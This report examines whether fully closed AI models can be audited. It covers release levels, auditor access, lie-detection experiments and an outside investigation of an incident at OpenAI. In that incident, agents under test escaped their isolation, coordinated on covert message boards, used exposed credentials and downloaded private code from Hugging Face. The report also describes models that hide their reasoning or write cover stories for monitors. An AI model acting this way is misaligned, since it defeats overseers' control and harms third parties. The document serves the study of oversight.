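# Auditability and contributor diversity as limits of fully closed AI models

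## What a fully closed model is, and the two objections to it

A fully closed AI model is one that nobody outside its developer can use, inspect or help to build. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs that write text and computer code and increasingly act on computers by themselves. A model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets by training it on very large collections of data. Anyone with the weights and the hardware can run the model, and anyone who also has the training data, the code and the records of training can work out a good deal about why it behaves as it does. The developer of a fully closed model shares none of this material and does not let outsiders send the model questions.

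Critics make two objections to fully closed models. One is that outsiders cannot audit them, so the only evidence that they are safe is the developer's word. The other is that the group shaping them is too narrow and therefore overlooks things. Both are claims about safety, and either could be wrong, since a company might test its own models thoroughly and hire widely. Defenders of closed models also argue that opening a powerful model gives it to people who want to do harm with it.

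### Six levels of release

"Closed" and "open" are the ends of a scale. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, divided the scale into six levels and placed well-known systems on it according to how their developers first released them. (Irene Solaiman works on policy at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download.)

| Level | What an outsider gets | Example, by first release |
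|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, though the developer may announce that the system exists | Gopher, Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions, with time between them for research on harms | GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | Use through an interface on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Queries from the outsider's own software, sometimes with the option of further training | GPT-3 |
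| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | GPT-J, BLOOM |

Solaiman defines a system as fully closed when every part of it is inaccessible outside the developer, "or even closed outside a specific subsection of an organization". In the most extreme case, only a select group inside the company knows that the system exists. But a fully closed system need not be secret. The public knew about both of Solaiman's examples, DeepMind's language model Gopher and Google's image generator Imagen, but could not try them. The developer of such a system chooses what to show. Solaiman notes that an image system's published samples may contain only animals and human silhouettes, so nobody can judge from them how it depicts people.

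People commonly call ChatGPT and Claude "closed" because their makers keep the weights private, but they are not fully closed, since anybody with an account can question them and publish the answers. They are API models, named after the application programming interface through which other software can query them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) rightly separates models that a laboratory keeps "completely private", such as DeepMind's Chinchilla, from GPT-4 and Claude 2, which their developers offered through an interface with controls. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calls the latter kind "closed-weight", which is more exact because it specifies which part is closed.

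The difference matters for both objections. Outsiders can learn a lot about a model from an interface alone. Solaiman mentions that researchers used a testing tool from the open collective EleutherAI to work out the undisclosed sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Outsiders cannot do this with a model that accepts no outside queries, so studies of API models are at best indirect evidence about fully closed ones.

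### What is fully closed in 2026

In Solaiman's survey of systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022, most of the closed ones came from Alphabet's research laboratories. In 2026 the fully closed models are mainly the leading companies' strongest systems, which staff use internally before release or without any release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that this internal use lasts weeks or months. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, and in April 2026 Anthropic still withheld it from general release. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the model could find more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities in networks whose owners believed they were highly secure.

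*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people there are debating whether to reserve future frontier models (the most capable ones) for internal use. Its more than two dozen sources are anonymous, but published results also suggest a gap between internal and public models. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how an "unreleased research version of Claude" had made progress on a problem close to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The model raised the proven minimum share of a certain function's zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Mills reports that by November an unreleased version had proved the hypothesis itself.

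The August result came from a model that has been announced but is still fully closed. Anthropic published the proof in a form that a computer can check, so any mathematician can verify the result without access to the model. Claims that the model is honest, or that it will not attack other people's computers, come with no such proof.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap between internal and released models to widen. If progress speeds up, he argues, a delay of the same number of weeks means a larger difference in ability. Companies also have incentives to hold models back, because releasing one takes work on misuse filters, interfaces and legal questions, which slows research, and each release that threatens more jobs may provoke the government or the public. This is a forecast, and nobody outside the companies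 has yet measured the gap.

Strictly speaking, a model stops being fully closed once an outside evaluator may query it under contract, even if the public never can. Most proposed remedies for closure are arrangements of this kind.

### What an auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as a structured evaluation of how well models and methods meet specific requirements. An audit is external when the people who carry it out do not work for the developer. It can cover more than a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to verify a company's safety and security claims and to examine its practices as a whole, including how it uses its models internally. A system's auditability is the degree to which outsiders can check such claims with the access, data, time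 and computing power they actually have.

There are several kinds of access to a model, and a single example makes them easier to tell apart. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model lies. A false answer is not enough to show this, because the model may be mistaken. The auditor has to find out whether the model gives false answers to questions it can answer correctly, and what causes it to do so.

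With black-box access, the auditor writes inputs and reads outputs. They can ask questions whose answers they know, then ask them again in a setting where a false answer would help the model finish its task. Answers that change with the setting are suspicious. But the auditor sees only the behaviour their questions draw out, and Casper and colleagues point out that there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

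Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that black-box evaluators sometimes also get the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. An auditor testing whether a model lies would naturally read this reasoning, but it can mislead them. Mills's sources describe advanced internal models that hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for whoever is monitoring them.

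Grey-box access adds some internal signals, commonly the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. If the model wrongly answered "no" but "yes" was almost as probable, the auditor learns that it nearly gave the correct answer. The probabilities alone do not show whether the model was lying or unsure.

White-box access gives an auditor the weights, the activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs) and the ability to train the model further. The auditor can then search for a pattern of activations that separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false, and see which pattern accompanies the suspect answer. They can also train a copy to answer candidly and see whether the missing knowledge appears. Casper and colleagues describe a variant in which the auditor may run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights.

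Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, including its training data, code, documentation and internal test results. With it, an auditor might discover that the people who scored answers during training preferred confident replies to honest ones, or that the company's staff had caught the model lying months earlier. The auditor could not learn either fact from the weights, so outside-the-box access is a separate kind of access rather than a higher level of the others.

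The meanings of "grey-box" and "white-box" vary, so a reader who sees the phrase "grey-box audit" has to find out what the auditors saw. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines grey-box access as access to deployment records, such as logs, prompts and traces of an agent's actions, but not to the weights. Its definition of white-box access includes the training data as well as the weights.

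Researchers disagree about how much access an audit requires. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum because it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Casper and colleagues could accept this, since they deny only that the minimum is enough for a rigorous audit. In practice, outsiders often get no more than the minimum. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) attributes this partly to competition, which has made companies more guarded about their data and designs. Outsiders can also have little time. Charnock and colleagues cite two outside bodies, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, that had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A fully closed model does not meet even the minimum, because outsiders have no access to it.

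### Who counts as a contributor

A contributor is anyone whose work or judgement shapes a model. Some contributors design the system, write its code, or collect and write its training data. Others score answers during training or try to make the finished model misbehave. Still others, such as doctors or members of a minority community, give their views when the developer consults them about the rules a model should follow. Contributors differ greatly in power. An engineer can change the model, a tester can report a fault, and a person who is consulted can only offer views that the developer may not act on.

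Contributor diversity is the range of countries, languages, disciplines, employers and social groups among these people. It can differ by role, as when a company has raters on four continents but all its engineers in one city. Employers matter because a staff that is otherwise diverse still answers to the same management. According to Solaiman, even when large companies open their systems, the contributors are people working towards the company's interests. These companies also tend to be based in Western countries, while their products are used worldwide. Solaiman argues that a system developed with fewer perspectives is more likely to work worse for some groups than for others. BLOOM, a language model that more than a thousand researchers built in the open, was an attempt to include more perspectives.

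Outside testers are relevant to both objections because they audit the model and, if the developer listens, also help to shape it. Charnock and colleagues expect outside reviewers to bring different expertise and methods, and they expect deeper access to help evaluators miss fewer dangers. That is plausible, but it makes the evidence harder to interpret. When outsiders find a fault that insiders missed, it may be because there were more of them, because they thought differently, or just because they had more time to look.

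### The argument in four links

Put together, the case against fully closed models runs as follows:

1. Closure keeps people out.
2. Fewer people, or less varied people, find fewer faults.
3. Faults that nobody finds do not get fixed.
4. Unfixed faults cause harm.

The argument needs all four, and the evidence for them is of different kinds. A safety outcome can be a fault found, a fault fixed or a harm avoided, and achieving one does not guarantee the next. For example, when Meta released its language model Galactica with a public demonstration, many users quickly pointed out dangers such as its use for disinformation, and Meta took the demonstration down within three days, as Solaiman recounts. Taking it down did not repair the model, and we can't tell from the episode how much harm was avoided.

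Closing a model keeps people out almost by definition, but it is much less certain that opening one lets people in. Solaiman and colleagues revised the earlier gradient on this point in 2025. A component may be available without being accessible, because access also takes resources, technical usability (a decent interface, for example) and utility, such as good documentation or coverage of a person's language. Running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B at reduced precision took at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000 at early 2025 prices, not including servers. For DeepSeek v3 the figure was $256,000. In a talk that spring, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) asked the audience who had used a language model through a text box and who had hosted one. Far fewer had hosted one. An open-weight model may therefore have fewer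 people examining it than an API model with a free chat window.

Whether a larger or more varied group of people finds more faults is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on what they can see. A company's own staff have the deepest technical access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* reports that outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that controlled testing does not bring out. A small team with access to the weights might be better at finding some faults, and a large group with only a chat window better at finding others.

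Openness could make a model's faults easier to find but harder to fix. When outsiders find a fault in an open-weight model, the repair may never reach the people who run it. Seger and colleagues observe that nothing obliges users to install a corrected version, and that those who want to exploit the flaw have good reason not to. The developer of a closed model only has to correct its own copies, and developers do find and repair faults without outside help.

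For fully closed models, the argument looks weakest at its fourth link, which is harm. This link holds for some faults and fails for others, depending on what the model can reach. A model with no public users cannot give the public bad medical advice. But companies now use such models as agents, with tools and network connections, and Brundage and colleagues stress that harm can arise from a model that never reaches an outside customer. Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face.

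The evidence comes from ten cases, a mix of experiments, incidents, access arrangements, laws and open projects. Each case tests one or more of these links, and support for one link does not establish the others.

### The case for keeping models closed

The main reason to keep a model closed is to control misuse. Seger and colleagues argue that anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards and train it towards harmful abilities without oversight. Publishing ordinary software tends to help defenders more than attackers, because many people spot flaws and repairs are easy. They expect the opposite for very capable models, whose flaws are slow to research and hard to fix. They also note that a release of weights cannot be undone if serious harm follows. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but Solaiman records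 that the weights leaked 12 days later.

A developer may also keep a model closed because of what releasing it would give away. Weights are worth stealing, and training methods are trade secrets in a very competitive business. Training data may contain personal information, or material whose authors never agreed to its publication. Brundage and colleagues want far more auditing than now takes place, but they accept that many details relevant to safety are "legitimately confidential".

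Some of these drawbacks arise even when auditors are the only outsiders given access. Charnock and colleagues list several: an evaluator could use word probabilities to infer a model's size and design, carry know-how from one company to a competitor, or misuse a version of the model that lacks its usual refusals. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. They think companies can probably manage these problems with measures used in other industries, such as non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms.

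Seger and colleagues compare publishing a model's weights with offering controlled access through an API. Their argument favours the API, but it does not show that a model should have no outside users at all. A defender of full closure must also assume that controls on an interface will fail, which is a reasonable concern with the strongest models. Determined users do get round refusals, and Solaiman acknowledges that even a system open only to queries remains vulnerable to attack. On this view, holding a model back is itself a safety measure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, counts a developer's willingness to do so "when something looks wrong" among the things that determine whether people lose control of AI. As chief executive of Anthropic, Amodei has an interest in leaving that judgement with developers, although the essay also calls for laws that would constrain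 them.

Patel argues that if a company's controls are too weak for the public to use a model, they are also too weak for the company to let that model build its successor, which Patel considers the most dangerous use of all. Patel would let companies take their time over safeguards, but would forbid them to develop a new model with the help of one that had not been in public use for at least 90 days. Anthropic concedes part of the point; its spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A defender of closure can answer that a company knows its own staff and can monitor how they use a model, which it cannot do with millions of strangers. That answer carries weight when the concern is misuse by people, but much less when the concern is a model that misbehaves on its own. The argument from irreversibility does not help here either, because a company that offers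 a model through an interface can switch the interface off, whereas it can never recall released weights.

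## An experiment on how much access an auditor needs

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that auditors cannot examine a model rigorously if they can only query it. Most outside audits of the leading models had relied on queries alone, and some companies had lobbied to limit auditors' access. In 2021, Google told the European Union, without giving evidence, that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code.

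One reason Casper and colleagues give is that an auditor can show that a fault exists by querying a model, but no finite number of queries can show that a fault is absent. Suppose the auditor suspects that a model adjusts its answers to suit a user's politics. Even after a thousand even-handed answers, the model might adjust the next one. An auditor with access to the model's activations could test whether anything inside the model distinguishes a user who claims to be conservative from one who claims to be liberal. Finding nothing would be much stronger evidence of even-handedness than the thousand answers.

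An auditor who has the weights can also calculate how each small change to an input would alter the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running such searches on an open-weight model and then trying the results on the closed ones. Such an auditor can also train a copy of the model further, which sometimes brings back harmful abilities that the developer had only suppressed. An auditor who can only send queries tests the whole product at once, and so cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter in front of it.

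These are good reasons to expect that deeper access helps. But Casper and colleagues surveyed techniques; they did not compare what auditors found with different levels of access, or ask whether more queries could make up for not having the weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also left open when an audit needs more than black-box access. Sarah Cen, who co-wrote that paper, returned to the question two years later. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied access, data and computing power together and measured how well an audit did with each combination.

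### How the experiment works

The experiment replaces the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network that does a single auditing job. The probe takes in whatever an auditor would be allowed to see and gives an answer, such as an estimate of how differently a model treats two groups of people. The researchers train it on cases where they know the right answer, then score it on cases it was not trained on.

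The experiment varies the auditor's access, data and computing power. At the lowest level of access, the auditor sees only the model's final answer. The next level adds the raw score or word probabilities behind that answer, and further levels add the model's hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its computation) one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. Data is the number of queries or recorded replies the auditor has. Computing power here means only the number of adjustable parameters in the probe and excludes the computation needed to run the model under audit.

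Goyal and colleagues then train probes for each combination in a grid. In the largest task, the grid has eight levels of access, seven amounts of data and five probe sizes, or 280 combinations for each model. They train 64 probes per combination, varying the data and the random starting points, so that the result does not depend on one lucky run.

Finally, they draw level curves through the grid, each joining combinations of resources that give equally good audits. Suppose one curve passes through a point with little access and many queries, and also through a point with more access and few queries. An auditor could then trade one resource for the other without making the audit worse, so the two are fungible. If extra queries never improve the audit, they cannot replace any other resource.

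The exchange rates depend partly on the probe. A better-designed probe might get more out of the same resources, so each score is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with them.

The researchers use two measures of quality. When the answer is a number, they use the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the estimate and the truth. If a model approves 60% of one group and 40% of another, the true gap is 0.20, and an estimate of 0.23 is off by 0.03. When the answer is yes or no, they use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

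### Fairness gaps

For the fairness task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, networks that take five numbers and output yes or no. One of the five numbers marks which of two groups a person belongs to. They rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it, so the gap in treatment between the groups varied widely across classifiers. The probe had to estimate a classifier's gap using 4 to 100 queries.

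Seeing more of the classifier's internals helped little, reducing the mean absolute error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and making more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. This is unsurprising because the gap is a difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs. For example, an auditor checking whether a bank approves fewer women than men needs many of the bank's decisions, but would learn little from its model's weights.

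*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), a study of language models, seems to point the other way. By working on a model's internals, it often found substantial bias where ordinary input-output tests had found little. Further tests that changed the inputs in a different way, without using the internals, confirmed the bias. The bias could therefore be detected from outputs alone, but only with the right inputs. Goyal and colleagues' fairness task doesn't test this use of internal access, because it fixes in advance both what the auditor measures and where the queries come from.

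### Swapped answers

In the manipulation task, the auditor tries to determine whether the developer is cheating by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. For example, if the auditor asks about an applicant whom a bank's model rejects, the bank could return the model's approval of a similar applicant. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task and made the swaps hard to spot by choosing substitutes that were close to the real query and led to the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

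With only the yes-or-no answers, the probe had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of its size or the number of queries. A "yes" alone doesn't show which input produced it. Adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers lose. Together, these gains brought the average to about 0.69. More queries also helped, up to about 100 per classifier, but only when the probe had access to more than the yes-or-no answers.

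One advantage of black-box audits, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, is that their results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. The manipulation task shows that this guarantee depends on the developer being honest.

The amount of access an auditor needs also depends on how skilfully the developer cheats. In a simpler version, Goyal and colleagues swapped in the nearest input with the opposite answer, without matching the confidence. These inputs lay close to the classifier's dividing line, so their raw scores were near zero. An auditor could detect the cheating almost perfectly from the raw score alone.

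An auditor of an API model can also send the same query from an ordinary customer's account and compare the two answers, a defence the experiment leaves out. A fully closed model has no customers, so its auditor has no second source to check against.

### Lies in four language models

Goyal and colleagues tested lie detection on four open-weight language models: Mistral (24 billion parameters), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion) and Qwen (72 billion). The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. In each transcript, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and a hidden instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. When instructed to deceive, Llama described Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, as a type of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine. A wrong answer counts as a lie only if the model reliably gets the same statement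 right under neutral instructions. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the hidden instruction.

Access to the model's hidden layers helped more than anything else, and nearly all of the gain came from the first layer added, the one nearest the output. On average, that layer raised the AUROC by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The table gives the average scores of the largest probes, which had 30,000 parameters.

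| Model | Reply text, 3,000 transcripts | Text and word probabilities, 3,000 transcripts | Text, probabilities and one hidden layer, 100 transcripts | Text, probabilities and one hidden layer, 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
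| Average | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

An auditor with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scores 0.92 on average. If the developer withdraws the hidden layer but provides 2,900 more transcripts, the average score falls to 0.90 if the auditor still has the word probabilities, and to 0.86 if they have only the text of the replies. So thirty times as much data almost makes up for the missing layer. An auditor with both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts scores 0.98.

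The models vary widely around the average. On Mistral the auditor gains from the exchange, and 1,000 transcripts would already have been enough. On Gemma the auditor neither gains nor loses. On Llama the loss is small, but on Qwen it is large, with the chance of rating an honest reply as more suspicious than a lie rising from about 2% to about 12%. An auditor couldn't predict from the experiment which of the four an unfamiliar model will resemble, so Goyal and colleagues warn that a rule about access based on one model may be wrong for another.

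Word probabilities were easier to replace, because more transcripts could make up for them. The auditor averaged 0.87 with the probabilities and 1,000 transcripts, and needed 3,000 transcripts to reach 0.86 without them.

More varied data might have improved the exchange rate for the hidden layer too. Each model's training transcripts covered only about 300 different statements, with several replies to each. By 3,000 transcripts, the probe's training set included every statement, and the last transcripts added mostly repeated earlier ones.

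Computing power mattered least in this task. A probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035, and logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, did about as well as the best neural networks.

### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

Goyal and colleagues also tested the trained probes on three kinds of lie absent from their training data. In one, a user announces a harmful plan and asks whether the model knows the answer to a dangerous question, and the model falsely says it does not. In another, the user asks for the answer and the model picks a wrong option. In the third, the model misdescribes its own character. Even with full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones.

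More access sometimes lowered a probe's score. When the lie was choosing a wrong option, the probe for Llama scored 0.41 from the text alone, 0.57 with word probabilities and 0.49 with all the hidden layers. Mistral followed the same pattern. For the other kinds of lie, more access generally helped. It raised the score on Qwen's false denials from 0.63 to 0.87 and the score on Gemma's false self-descriptions from 0.65 to 0.79.

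The 0.87 is less impressive than it looks because many of the honest replies in that test admitted knowledge, so a probe could score well just by telling "yes" from "no". When the researchers kept only the replies that denied knowledge, the score for Qwen fell to 0.62, but that figure is rough because few of those denials were honest.

Extra data could also hurt. Increasing the transcripts from 100 to 3,000 lowered scores on unfamiliar lies by 0.015 to 0.028 on average for probes with access to hidden layers. A likely explanation is that these probes had learned to recognise something specific to their training, perhaps the effect of an instruction to lie, and that more detail let them fit it more closely. Consistent with this, the drop among Llama's unfamiliar lies was smallest for the false self-descriptions, where the hidden instructions can also include an instruction to lie.

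This is a serious problem for using such a detector on a frontier model, where the important lies are those the model wasn't instructed to tell. An auditor can't collect labelled examples of a kind of lie that nobody has caught yet. The experiment is a reason to distrust a score of 0.98 on familiar lies, but it does not support withholding hidden layers, since an auditor who has them can still ignore them.

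### Auditors who choose their own questions

A probe can't fully stand in for a human auditor because it works only with the queries it is given and can't follow up on an odd answer. Two other experiments in 2026 used AI systems as investigators, which, like a person, can decide what to ask next.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. They further trained each version not to admit to its behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated them and could make ten guesses about the behaviour at the end of each investigation. Using only ordinary chat, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs.

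The auditor succeeded in 52% to 58% of runs with the three best tools, all of which were black-box. With each tool, a helper model wrote many varied prompts that queried the target in an unusual way, such as supplying the first words of its reply or having it continue raw text. These methods don't need access to the target's weights or activations, but they need more control over the input than a public chat window offers.

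The white-box tools did less well. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by between three and four percentage points. One tool altered the model's activations to make it more honest, but the model then often confessed to faults it did not have, and the investigator wasted time on them. Overall success with that tool was 22.3%, well below ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators often had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it. They think this may improve as investigators become more capable, so the low value of white-box access in their study may partly reflect the investigator's limits.

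Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used a much stronger investigator on much simpler targets. They built models that predict death or disability after a stroke and planted one flaw each in 24 of them, such as underestimating the risk for some group of patients. GPT-6 Astra audited each flawed model three times using only queries, and found the flaw in 69 of the 72 runs. Access to the weights hardly improved its descriptions of two neural networks. The descriptions scored 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without, where 1 is a perfect match.

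A stroke model has only 25 inputs, so an investigator can explore it far more thoroughly than it could explore a language model. The instructions also named the three kinds of flaw to look for, and a program that Liu and Yang wrote for those three kinds found all 24. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of those that could be judged right or wrong, 60% failed the study's check, mostly because the effects were tiny. An investigator with query access can evidently find a large fault of a known kind in a small model, but Casper and colleagues were more concerned with rare failures that nobody has thought to test for.

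In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran the closest comparison with human auditors, a game in which four teams tried to discover a language model's hidden objective. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had only API access, did not. This result favours deeper access, but only one team lacked it, and Goyal and colleagues note that access in this game included training data as well as weights. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

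### How far the results carry over to frontier models

Goyal and colleagues present their framework as a tool for researchers, not as a way to conduct an audit. Drawing the curves requires every level of access and the right answers, which an auditor of a private model lacks. Lies made up roughly half of the replies in their test but are presumably much rarer in ordinary use, where even a detector with a high AUROC may raise many false alarms for each lie it catches.

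The experiment covers only part of what Casper and colleagues mean by white-box access. The probes read activations, but nobody trained the target models further or used their weights to search for inputs that cause failures. The finding that extra access soon stops helping therefore applies only to reading more layers. The experiment does not show how much an auditor would gain from the other techniques, or from training data and internal documents.

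The three tasks also don't test whether an auditor can work out why a model misbehaved. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* describes a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can search its logs for a malicious instruction, and the company that made the model can check whether someone tampered with its training data. A regulator who sees only the assistant's replies can establish what it did but can say much less about the cause. This is a thought experiment without measurements, but more replies seem unlikely to show the regulator what was in the training data.

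Better methods can also reduce the access an audit needs. Auditors have normally relied on word probabilities to check whether a language model has already seen a test's questions in training. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses only the model's text output. The evidence is concentrated in a few revealing words, and targeting those words took about a third as many queries as spreading the queries evenly would have. Deeper access can also save queries. Charnock and colleagues point out that with word probabilities an evaluator can directly estimate how likely a model is to behave in some way, instead of asking it repeatedly and counting.

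Access, data and computing power can therefore substitute for one another in some audits, within limits. This is most useful for API models, where anyone with an account and enough money can collect thousands of replies. For a question about average behaviour, those replies may be more useful than access to the weights. Outsiders cannot buy replies from a fully closed model. The developer has to supply them and decides which to hand over, so an auditor who accepts more data in place of activations still depends on the developer for access.

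## The outside investigation of OpenAI's unreleased model

In August 2026, three outside researchers studied a fully closed model from records that its developer supplied. The month before, AI agents at OpenAI had broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but many found a way to leave one another messages on a shared internal service. Some then reached the internet, found exposed login details there, and got into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran their own code on those systems and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its usual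 safeguards against hacking removed.

OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found, what OpenAI let them see and how much they trust the result. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist.

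### The terms

The two sides reached their agreement on July 29. They planned a visit of two days, which grew into three visits and six days at OpenAI's offices. The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
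4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the design of the test contribute to their misbehaviour?

OpenAI added the last question and set the period to be investigated, from June 26, when an agent first gained administrator access to the shared service, to July 13, when Hugging Face shut the agents out. Nearly all the records the investigators saw dated from July 7 or later. At their request, OpenAI also gave them the transcript of the agent that gained access on June 26. It shows the agent finding a message board that other agents had already set up, so the behaviour began before the period they could study.

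The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general terms, but OpenAI could remove any other nonpublic information from the report. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and in response the investigators corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. One noted removal concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model.

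The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 excerpts to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others, but left out at least one because they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it.

METR and Redwood took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. They could not query the research model, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data and OpenAI's staff collected it. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

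Unusually, the investigators had outside-the-box access, through internal records and conversations with staff, but lacked even black-box access to the model they most needed to understand.

The agreement left a great deal out of scope:

- the agents' use of improvised message boards during training, which began in May;
- their later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after July 13;
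- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the security breach extended;
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and of its planned repairs;
- whether the misbehaviour belonged to a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how training produced the behaviour, and how to correct it.

So the investigators could ask what the agents did, but hardly anything about how OpenAI had trained, contained or supervised them. METR itself thinks a thorough investigation needs more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access METR has called for. METR thinks the last item in the table would help with an even deeper investigation.

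| Access METR has called for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct what happened | About 1,300 transcripts by the third visit, nearly complete for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of training data for similar incidents | None |
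| Retraining without parts of the data, to see which parts caused the behaviour | None |

OpenAI searched its own training records and reports that attempts to probe infrastructure beyond the task became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. It also says that the model trained during a period when agents had an unintended message board and internet access. OpenAI is the only source for these facts, which are the most important ones about why the attack happened.

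### How more records changed the findings

On their first visit, Wijk and colleagues began with about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the message board. OpenAI gave them about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, a full copy of the main board, which had 1.2 million entries. In their first draft, they said they could not draw confident conclusions. They proposed a wider set of data, but OpenAI preferred to go ahead with the data the researchers already had because assembling the rest would take substantial time.

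OpenAI had chosen these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. On the second visit, the investigators tested how complete the set was. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three. OpenAI looked harder and found six, then repeated the test with about 300 such messages and traced only a quarter of them, so most of the activity was missing from the set.

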